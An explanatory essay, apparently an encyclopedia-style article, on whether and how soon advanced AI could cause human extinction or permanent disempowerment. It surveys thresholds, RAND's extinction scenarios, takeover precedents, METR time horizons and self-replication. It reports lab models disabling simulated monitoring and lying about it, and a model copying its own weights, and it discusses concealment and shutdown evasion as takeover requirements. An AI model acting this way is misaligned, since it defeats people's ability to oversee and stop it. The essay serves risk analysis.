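# Whether advanced AI will become capable of destroying the world, and how soon

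## What does it mean for an AI to be able to destroy the world?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) traces this worry to Samuel Butler's 1872 book *Erewhon*, which Alan Turing later cited when he wrote about machines taking control.

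No AI system known to the public can end human civilisation today, and experts disagree about whether that will last. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the disagreement. Some experts find even human extinction plausible. Others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

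People disagree about whether and when AI will be able to destroy the world partly because "destroying the world" can mean several different events. An AI able to cause one of them might be nowhere near able to cause another.

### Extinction, disempowerment and recoverable disaster

Extinction means that no living human remains. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that this outcome needs its own evidence, because showing that AI could do terrible damage does not show that it could kill everyone. People live far apart and in very different circumstances, and some would adapt even to an unprecedented disaster. An argument for extinction therefore has to show that a harmful process would start, have physical effects, spread, defeat attempts to stop it, bring down civilisation, and then defeat the survivors' attempts to stay alive. Each step needs separate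 evidence, and an AI that could wreck the world's banks and power grids would be capable of perhaps half of them.

In permanent disempowerment, people survive, possibly in comfort, but lose their influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way to regain it. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three senses of disempowerment. Domination means that AI holds illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to feed and house themselves and build decent lives. Disenfranchisement, the sense closest to an existential catastrophe, means that humanity loses influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

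Disempowering humanity would be easier than causing its extinction in one respect and harder in another. The AI would not need to reach every last person, but it would have to keep its power permanently, against billions of people who might want it back. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would take extremely strong AI power, and calls the case for expecting such power speculative.

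That reasoning applies to a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity against its will. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could lose power without AI seizing it. As AI replaces human labour and thought in the economy, culture and the state, forms of influence that depend on people being needed, such as voting and consumer choice, weaken. This would require AI that can do the work of many good employees and officials, which takes different skills from defeating an army.

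Humanity could recover from some catastrophes. *Existential Risks*, a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, called such disasters "endurable", though not acceptable, and gave as examples a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years. Forecasters have defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. An AI could cause a catastrophe short of extinction if it set off a disaster and then failed, was shut down or abandoned the effort. A disaster is existential if humanity can never recover from it, so a collapse that left millions alive but permanently unable to rebuild would also qualify.

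### Loss of control

Policymakers mostly use the term "loss of control" instead, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control either impossible or extremely costly. Gruetzemacher distinguishes these two cases. If control can still be regained, governments have options, up to shutting down power grids and accepting the resulting harm. If it can't, no response plan can change the outcome, though that outcome need not be extinction.

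Usage elsewhere is looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed existing definitions of loss of control and found that they differ on basic points. Some tie it to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some texts imply that the loss is irreversible, but the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not. Stix and colleagues then plotted 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and by how hard each would be to interrupt, using economic damage as a stand-in for both. They sorted them into "deviation" (easy to contain), "bounded" loss of control (containable, perhaps at great cost) and "strict" loss of control, which means extinction. They left out disempowerment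 as too uncertain, and it would also be hard to value in dollars.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control more broadly, as the ability to set goals and reliably reach them. By that definition, people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence, and have been able to for a long time. This definition is reasonable, but it makes "loss of control" a poor guide to whether a system could end civilisation. The narrower definition in the *International AI Safety Report* is more useful for judging that.

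### Ability, inclination and surroundings

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for a loss of control. The AI must have sufficient capabilities and a tendency to use them in harmful ways, and people must have deployed it in an environment that gives it access and opportunity.

Whether AI will become able to destroy the world is a question about the first condition, capability. The relevant abilities include planning and acting over long periods, deceiving and persuading people, evading monitoring, and copying itself to new machines. Experts disagree on which combination would be enough, and at what level, though the report judged in February 2026 that current systems fell short. Propensity, or what AI systems will be inclined to do, is a separate debate. An AI could undermine human control without being inclined to, because a person could direct it to do so.

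How much ability an AI would need to destroy the world depends on its environment. Bengio and colleagues break the environment into the importance of the systems an AI works with, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has permission to take. An AI with access to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks, even if the chatbot runs on the more capable model. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that even if a system is a brilliant hacker in absolute terms, what matters is how it fares against the defences of its own time, which other AI may have strengthened.

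Sienicki and Sienicki put this as a difference:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

Here C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has serious consequences, C_control is the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, restrain and interrupt them, and G is the gap between the two. Neither quantity has an agreed scale, so the formula can't be used to calculate anything. Whether the gap is widening also doesn't settle whether it is safe, because that depends on how large the gap is. The formula does show that a change in either AI capability or control can affect whether AI is able to destroy the world. Gruetzemacher's proposals would strengthen control. If people kept a physical off-switch for energy supplies, some otherwise irreversible situations would become reversible, though still very damaging, without any AI becoming less capable.

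The danger threshold, then, is the level of ability, *in given circumstances*, at which a system could cause an existential catastrophe.

### Four proposed thresholds

Several people have tried to define that level. Carlsmith describes systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. And they model the world accurately enough to predict what gaining or keeping power would achieve. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but models only the game. Carlsmith deliberately set the threshold low enough to include systems that might not be threatening on their own, and doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient for danger.

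The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead defines AI as takeover-capable once plausible action by known human institutions within a few months might no longer prevent a takeover. This can happen in either of two ways. The AI might be able to take over by itself despite such action. An AI running loose inside one company does not count if better security, imposed from outside, would defeat it. Alternatively, a group of humans might be able to use the AI to seize power almost at once and then resist any intervention.

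An earlier version of Greenblatt's definition was met if a takeover would have a better than one-in-four chance in a world where nobody else had powerful AI. The objection was that the result depended mostly on this assumption, since a company with a permanent monopoly on powerful AI might qualify with the models it already has. The newer wording avoids this problem by using the world as it is, but it still depends on what counts as a plausible intervention. For example, if a large country builds its own chip industry and puts its data centres underground, it is far from obvious what outsiders could do except cause delay, and Greenblatt counts delay as success.

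In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who edits the AI newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, proposed the concept of self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems that, with the machines and industry supporting them, could keep running and copying themselves if every human died. Superintelligence is the oldest and most demanding of the four concepts.

| Threshold | What it measures | What it leaves vague | When it might be crossed |
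|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's advanced, planning, strategically aware systems | Skill at tasks that bring power, plus planning and a grasp of what power is for | Which tasks, and how many; the answer shifts with technology | Probably first |
| Greenblatt's takeover-capable AI | Whether institutions could still prevent a takeover | Which interventions are plausible | Earlier if defences are weak, later if they are strong |
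| Cotra's self-sufficient AI | Whether AI could survive without people | How replaceable the last human workers are | Depends on robots and factories as well as ability |
| Superintelligence | Intellectual ability compared with the best humans | How far above them, and with what access to the world | Possibly last, but it needs no robots |

Carlsmith's threshold is fairly sure to come first, because he set the bar low, but the other three could come in almost any order. AI might take power before it was self-sufficient, while people still ran the mines and power stations under its direction. A superintelligence confined to a few guarded data centres might be neither self-sufficient nor able to take over. Greenblatt's threshold tracks the danger of takeover most closely because it depends on the state of human defences, but for the same reason no laboratory test of a model could show that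 the model had crossed it.

### Why "human-level" is a poor marker

Most public discussion uses a different measure, the arrival of "human-level" AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Carlsmith lists three meanings of "human-level". The first is that a system is in some general sense as intelligent as a person. The second is that one system can do anything a given human can, which leaves open whether that human is average or the best alive. The third is that machines do nearly every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI could reach these levels years apart. Some commentators thought Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less met OpenAI's definition of AGI, but Cotra replied that it could not yet run a vending machine at a profit.

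Both sides could cite real evidence because AI ability is uneven, or "jagged". Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science, yet struggled to count the objects in a picture or to recover from basic errors in a long piece of work. Cotra similarly observed that AI agents beat human experts on one-shot tasks but did worse on long, open-ended projects, partly because they were bad at learning on the job. The weak spots change from one generation of models to the next, but the unevenness has persisted through several generations.

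A system might become dangerous while still failing at things a child can do, if it is strong in hacking, weapons research or persuasion and its weaknesses do not get in the way. Another system could be far better than any human at most of what a takeover requires and still fail, because the abilities have to work together, in sequence and over a long time, and a single weakness can expose the attempt.

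Using a person as the measure is also a problem because an AI trying to seize power would face governments, companies and armies with the best technology available, including other AI. As Carlsmith notes, an AI could be far better than the best individual worker and still be unable to beat these organizations.

### The core argument

People who think AI will become able to destroy the world, and perhaps soon, rely on an argument that runs roughly as follows.

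1. Some reachable level of ability would be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Sceptics who stress the resilience of a dispersed species are attacking this premise. It depends on whether anything an AI might use could kill or subdue everyone, and on whether AI would first have to manage without people.

2. The limits that keep present systems below that level are contingent. They come from how engineers build and deploy AI now, and are not limits on machines as such. Carlsmith's comparison with the brain lends some support: neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, against some two billion cycles for a computer chip, and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. That shows there is room above human ability, though it does not show how hard the room is to reach. The question to settle is what holds today's systems back, and whether those limits will last.

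3. Several forces are removing the limits. AI systems are growing more numerous, faster and more skilled, and people keep handing them more access. Two questions test whether this is enough: could AI that is no smarter than people win by numbers and speed, and what would abilities far beyond human add?

4. Some of these forces feed on themselves. Bales describes two such loops. AI tools help researchers build better AI, which makes better tools; and profitable AI attracts money for research, which leads to more profit. Diminishing returns could stall either one. So it matters how fast AI-run research could take systems past human level.

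5. AI may therefore cross the danger threshold, and may cross it early. "Early" raises the question of whether a system could become dangerous well before superintelligence. It also raises the question of dates: how forecasters arrive at them, what weight to give the warnings that AI company staff issued in September 2026, and whether earlier forecasts came out too late or too early.

Some steps in the argument are more essential than others. Even if AI never came to accelerate its own development, ordinary progress could still make systems capable of destroying the world, only later and with more warning. Carlsmith likewise holds that serious risks can arise without rapid escalation, and adds that anyone who expects feedback loops to explode instead of petering out must justify that expectation. The argument does depend on its first premise, that some combination of tools and circumstances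 would let an AI kill or permanently subdue humanity. If that premise is false, AI could not destroy the world, however fast it progressed or however capable it became.

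## Could anything an AI might use kill or subdue everyone?

In May 2025, Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, tested this premise in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. In the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer (2025) says the team hypothesized that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered.

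Three researchers set aside their scepticism about AI risk and tried to work out how an AI could kill everyone. They asked whether it could succeed, not whether it would want to, and counted only complete extinction as success. They examined how AI might exploit three dangers that many people already regard as existential: nuclear war, disease and climate change.

### Nuclear weapons, disease and heat

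Nine countries hold more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. A RAND team concluded that even if an AI launched all of them, some people would most likely survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and even detonations over the places with the most fuel to burn would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. Being spread around the world doesn't protect humanity from everything, since some past cataclysms might have wiped us out had they happened now, as ÓhÉigeartaigh notes in *Extinction of the human species* (2025). RAND claims that today's arsenals fall short of that scale, but arsenals can grow, and in the 1980s they held more than 60,000 warheads.

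The team also considered how AI might bring about a launch. A government could deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI could also deceive leaders with political disinformation or false technical data, or gain unauthorised control of the weapons. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the researchers as saying they found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

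Disease worried them more. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To bring a population of 8.2 billion below 5,000, a disease would have to spare fewer than one person in 1.6 million. The 800,000 survivors would be scattered, though. A city of a million would have about 100 of them, without a working hospital or water supply, and many might soon die from other causes.

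The team nevertheless judged disease a plausible extinction threat, because engineered pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone they reached. The main obstacle is that communities would isolate themselves if they saw such a pandemic coming, and the AI would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not determine whether extinction by disease was likely, but could not rule it out.

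Even if AI made ordinary climate change worse, people would still have somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But industry can produce greenhouse gases that are far more potent than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave no habitable place on Earth. In its report, as quoted by The Sociable, the team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

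These three assessments consider each method separately, but an attacker could combine methods, as the RAND researchers acknowledge. A pathogen would not need to be more than 99 percent lethal if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people survived, and a small, impoverished population might not survive the next natural disaster. Three disasters that each killed 99 percent of those remaining would reduce humanity from 8.2 billion to 82 million, then to 820,000, then to about 8,200. That calculation probably overstates the deaths, because it assumes that who survives each disaster is a matter of luck. People who escape a pandemic are likely to be remote and self-reliant, which would also help them survive a nuclear winter.

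Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about but can't be ruled out. That seems a fair reading of the findings, and it is less reassuring than the hypothesis. The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis easier to defend than it looks. Nobody can conclusively describe how an unprecedented event would unfold, so failing to do so is only weak evidence that the event can't happen.

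### Four things an AI would need

The team identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction, and concluded that an AI lacking any one of them would fail:

- an objective of causing extinction
- control over the key physical systems, such as nuclear launch or chemical manufacturing
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it is doing for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to support it

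If that is right, defenders need to block only one of the four. But the team also thought it plausible that someone could build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, so it matters how permanent each barrier is.

The **objective** depends on what an AI is inclined to do, though a human user with murderous aims could also supply it. RAND included it because none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. That holds for an AI working covertly in a world that people still run, but it is less clear for an AI already in charge of most industry. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect powerful AI to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing other goals, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu recount in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Such an AI would be powerful and indifferent to people, but would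 not have extinction as its objective.

**Control of physical systems** is a real barrier today, but it depends on human decisions. Governments choose whether to connect AI to nuclear command, and companies choose which machines it may operate. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that operators may widen a system's role over time, so the restrictions at first deployment are a poor guide to later ones. For the pathogen scenario, RAND's team thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots. Building such robots is an engineering problem, and an AI could pay people to help.

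An AI would also need **persuasion and concealment**, and concealment is much harder. It could get people to help by hiring them for harmless-looking tasks, each a small part of the whole. But in the heating scenario, producing a few hundred million tonnes of gas would take factories, raw materials, electricity and shipping on the scale of a major global industry, and the AI would have to disguise all of it from inspectors, competitors and its own workforce. Better monitoring could keep concealment difficult even as AI improves, but it would matter much less if the AI controlled the governments doing the monitoring.

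**Survival without people** is the requirement that looks most solid at present, because a disaster that killed enough people would also shut down the power stations and data centres that AI runs on. This obstacle would last only until machines can keep those running themselves, and it may not apply to every scenario. RAND's team argued that an AI would have to take further action after society began to collapse in order to kill the survivors. That makes sense for a pandemic, but it is much less obvious for the heating gases, which once released would go on warming the planet for centuries whether or not any AI was still running. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point about failures in general, arguing that in a sufficiently vulnerable system one action could start a process that continues by itself. However, the planet would take years to heat up, and people would use that time to fight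 back.

None of the four requirements is a permanent barrier, though concealing industrial-scale activity could remain very hard. The requirements also aren't independent. An AI that is good at persuasion can get people to give it access to physical systems, and one with enough physical control has less need to persuade or hide. Giving each requirement a low probability and multiplying the four together would therefore underestimate the danger.

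Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics, regardless of one's views about AI. Each of these would make it harder for an AI to cause extinction. He argues against halting AI development because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain.

### Control is cheaper than extinction

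The Existential Risk Observatory replied the next month. Its *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) argues that the team answered the wrong question, because those who seize power seldom do it by killing all their subjects. They show enough strength, and destroy enough of the other side's ability to resist, that everyone else gives up.

Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. By the Observatory's figures the bombing killed 1,150 people, after which a country of 9 million surrendered:

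1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013 percent

That is one death for every 7,800 inhabitants. At the same rate, about a million deaths would be enough to subdue a world of 8.2 billion. The Covid-19 pandemic killed several times as many. RAND's hypothetical pathogen, by contrast, kills 99.99 percent of humanity and still does not cause extinction.

The bombing was only one reason the Netherlands surrendered. The German army had invaded four days earlier, more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers died in the fighting, and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities. Counting the soldiers raises the share of the population killed to about 0.04 percent, which is still tiny. A more serious problem with the example is that no fixed death rate makes a country surrender. The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people in the same war, roughly one in seven of its population, and never surrendered. The Dutch gave up because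 they judged further resistance pointless, and an AI would have to make nearly every country reach the same judgement, including those with nuclear weapons.

Surrendering to an AI would also differ from surrendering to an army. Germany had officers to accept the surrender, soldiers to enforce it and a use for Dutch workers, so ordinary people could expect to live if they stopped fighting. People who believed an AI meant to exterminate them would have no such reason to stop, although the AI could lie about its plans. It would also need robots or human collaborators to enforce its orders. And people could shut down the power grids and data centres that AI depends on, because they run them, while the Dutch had no similar way to disable the German army.

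An AI would have one advantage over the occupiers of the Netherlands, because if all of humanity surrendered, no allies would be left to rescue it. The Dutch government carried on from London, and Allied armies ended the occupation after five years.

The Rotterdam case therefore supports the Observatory's general point that control can require far fewer deaths than extinction. It supports very little of the Observatory's arithmetic, because one bombing is not enough to estimate how many deaths control would require.

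An AI might not need anyone to surrender. The Observatory suggests that it could manipulate the media until people no longer wished to resist, or steal money and pay people to do whatever it needed. There is some historical support for the idea that a small force can get others to do most of its fighting. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) examines European conquerors who took large regions within a few years. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and local allies made up nearly all of the army that defeated the Aztecs. The Spanish had better weapons, though not overwhelmingly better, and they exploited existing hostilities.

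Kokotajlo, who is not a historian, says the cases are suggestive but prove nothing about AI. Epidemics badly weakened the Aztecs and the Incas, and the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque mostly captured trading ports, not whole civilisations. The conquerors could also live off the land they took, which software can't do. Still, the cases count against the assumption that an attacker must start with resources comparable to the defender's.

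The Observatory argues that once an AI had secure control, it could cause human extinction by any means and over any length of time. It would no longer have to hide, and it could have people build whatever it needed to replace them. RAND's team excluded permanent disempowerment from the start, so its findings can't be evidence against that outcome.

An equation from Sienicki and Sienicki shows how the two positions fit together:

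P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

E is an existential catastrophe of any kind. C is a civilisation-scale disaster caused with the help of AI. Q is the probability that humanity avoids every existential outcome if C happens. RAND's evidence about survivors bears only on the part of Q that concerns extinction. The Observatory is mostly worried about the last term, which covers cases where humanity permanently loses power without such a disaster.

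To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a disaster is 10 percent and humanity would survive it 99 times in 100. The chance that a disaster wipes out humanity is then 0.1 percent. If there is also a 2 percent chance of a takeover without a disaster, the total is 2.1 percent, nearly all of it from the possibility that RAND did not study. Someone could therefore accept all of RAND's findings about survival and still think the overall danger is high.

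### Can a list of weapons limit a smarter opponent?

The Observatory also criticises RAND's method, saying that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three known dangers, and that the team was trying to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its members. The list omits some familiar dangers too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation.

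Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument in a short talk (*A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*). People playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can easily predict that they will lose but not exactly how, because anyone who could predict its moves could play equally well. Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how the book generalises this into "hard calls" and "easy calls". For an ice cube in a cup of water, it is a hard call to predict the path of each molecule as the ice melts, but an easy call to predict that it will melt.

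In a stronger form of the argument, people would fail to recognise the winning move even if they saw it. *Strong uncontainability*, an essay on AI theory, imagines asking someone from the 10th century how people a thousand years later might cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room. They would not think of air conditioning, and a blueprint wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity could drive a compressor. A present-day list of weapons might have similar gaps.

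Whether superior intelligence gives an AI an advantage depends on how well people understand the domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives noughts and crosses as a case where it is useless, since a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw. *Rich domain* describes the other extreme, "rich" domains, which have too many possible strategies for people to search and whose known rules don't allow firm limits on what could happen. Human psychology is rich. Chemistry is much less so, and *Strong uncontainability* accepts that no intelligence could turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* argues that the physics of energy is so well understood that any energy technology a superintelligence built would probably be something humans had at least considered.

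This suggests that some of RAND's limits are firmer than others. Physics limits how much ash a given number of warheads can produce, and being clever doesn't create more warheads. But no analyst has a reliable upper limit on what an AI could persuade a general, a factory manager or a whole electorate to do.

If one of the listed methods would work, extinction is possible, and unknown methods could only add to the danger. But showing that every listed method would fail doesn't rule out methods that aren't on the list. The Observatory's objection is therefore weaker against RAND's more worrying findings, on heating and disease, than against its reassuring one about nuclear weapons.

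### Testing a claim that names no weapon

The chess argument is hard to disprove if its proponents need not say how an AI would win. Barnett and colleagues, who run an AI company, make this objection to Yudkowsky and Soares. They call a theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence, not earlier systems. Their main target is the claim that AI will have alien motives, but the same objection applies to a claim about capability. The Observatory partly concedes this, saying that number crunching could do little to prove or disprove its own scenarios.

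Yet people can test a prediction about who will win, without knowing how, by changing the odds and seeing what happens. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an amateur who played ten games against Stockfish with the program's queen removed and lost only one. The amateur avoided blunders and traded pieces at every opportunity. In the usual scoring, where a queen is worth nine points, the human began with 39 points of material against 30. Trading off all the bishops and knights would make it 27 against 18, which would raise the human's advantage from 30 percent to 50 percent and leave a simpler position with fewer opportunities for traps.

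Humanity would start a conflict with AI with a much larger advantage than an extra queen, because it has nearly all the factories, soldiers and territory. Stockfish's victory over an amateur is easy to predict only when the two sides start level. An amateur who starts ahead can try to simplify the game, and humanity could do something roughly similar by cutting networks and shutting down data centres.

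However, readers discussing *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* pointed to LeelaQueenOdds, a program designed to play without its queen. Ordinary engines choose moves as if the opponent will reply perfectly, so when they are far behind they give up most of their promising attacks. LeelaQueenOdds is designed to play against strong but fallible humans, and it does extremely well despite the missing queen. The large material advantage that protected the amateur in the experiment against a program that was merely better at chess is much weaker protection against one built to exploit human mistakes.

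Chess has fixed rules and no third parties, so none of this yields a probability for the real world, though it does show what useful evidence would look like. Barnett and colleagues observe that there is a long continuum between an agent with no power and one that could easily take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle because it would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer anyone. If AI passes through that middle range, people can watch how it does in smaller contests.

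Sienicki and Sienicki propose measurements of this sort. Researchers can't experiment with extinction, but they can estimate how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often people then stop it, and how quickly essential services recover from a disruption. If AI systems kept losing such contests even with generous access and time to prepare, that would count against the easy call that AI would win. If they began to win while defenders still had every material advantage, the size and dispersal of the human population would be much less reassuring, at least as protection against a takeover.

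## What holds today's systems back, and will those limits last?

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current AI systems could not cause a loss of control, for three reasons. AI agents, which are systems that use tools and act over many steps, failed on long tasks. They also could not reliably keep themselves running when people tried to shut them down. And although some models in laboratory experiments disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers noticed.

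How long these limits last depends on what causes them. Some come from physics, and no engineer can remove them. Some are engineering problems that rich companies are working hard to solve. Others are human choices, such as a bank's refusal to open an account for software, and people can reverse those at any time.

### Endurance on long tasks

At the start of 2026, AI agents lost track of their progress on long jobs and often could not get past unexpected obstacles. Bengio and colleagues estimated that these agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

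The best-known measure of endurance comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a human expert would take over each one. It then has a model attempt them all, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task. The curve can be written as:

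p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p is the model's chance of success, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore can't be relied on to finish a 27-hour job, and the figure doesn't measure how long the model works. Suppose k is 1, so that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The model would then succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The 99 percent figure would matter a great deal to an AI trying to seize power, because one visible failure could expose it.

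The horizon has grown quickly from about an hour in March 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the leader in January 2026, and about 12 hours for its successor, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. The February report had given a doubling time of seven months, the average since 2019.

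The rate of growth is better established than the horizons themselves. METR's estimate of 12 hours came with a range of 5.3 to 66, partly because there were few very long tasks and METR had often guessed how long people would need for them. METR (2026) noted in March that its suite of about 230 tasks contained none longer than 30 hours, and that fitting other reasonable curves would cut recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent however the calculation treated uncertainty about human times. But a consistent error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

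The same proportional increase in task length is also harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for them. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, which was all above 30 minutes.

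### Work that nobody can check automatically

A more serious problem is that a computer can check the answers to METR's main tasks. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where success is easy to verify. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

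METR's November update included some work of that kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below" it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong of Epoch AI tried six models on the organisation's own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

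In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the gap is enormous, based on data that OpenAI and Google published about how their own staff use AI. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that at an 80 percent success rate, models could handle real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

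Those ratios are uncertain, partly because Naam's METR-based figures are converted from a general index of AI capability rather than measured directly. Employees may also give AI some tasks that no one could complete, which would make the real-work horizon look too short. Even if the true ratio were only ten, the models would still manage less than an hour of ordinary work at that level of reliability. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because real-work horizons grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

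A takeover would involve a lot of work that is hard to check. An AI would have to judge which people to trust, when to act and whether anyone had become suspicious, and it might not learn for months whether it was right. METR's 27-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to how close AI is to being able to carry out a takeover, though it is a better guide to how well AI can write the software a takeover would need.

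Even so, AI might not need ever longer horizons, because, as Cotra observes, very long projects usually break down into shorter ones. Debugging a single error is inherently a one-hour task, but a year of software development consists mostly of smaller jobs that different people can do. If that were entirely true, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since people on a large project benefit from understanding the whole, but it might work for a surprisingly large class of software. It seems less likely to work for a secret campaign against opponents who react, because each part would depend on how they had responded to the last.

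No law of physics prevents a computer from working on one project for a year. Sustaining work for that long is an engineering problem, and engineers are solving it much faster for tasks whose results can be checked than for other tasks.

### Persistence against shutdown

To survive a shutdown, an AI would need copies of itself on machines that its developer doesn't control. It would have to copy its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, which anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied what researchers had presented as its own weights to new servers. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two older models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on the separate steps of replication. The models did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but their results on other steps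 varied. Outside the laboratory, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent a cloud server.

File size does little to stop a model's weights from being copied elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which a gigabit-per-second connection could send in a little over two hours. Developers have to add their own barriers, as Anthropic does by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its most protected weights.

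Some models don't need to be stolen, because companies publish their weights for anyone to download. The *2026 Singapore Consensus*, a July report on research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), estimates that these "open-weight" models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. No company can recall every copy of a published model. But a copy runs only if someone supplies a machine and pays for electricity, and it stops when the owner turns the machine off.

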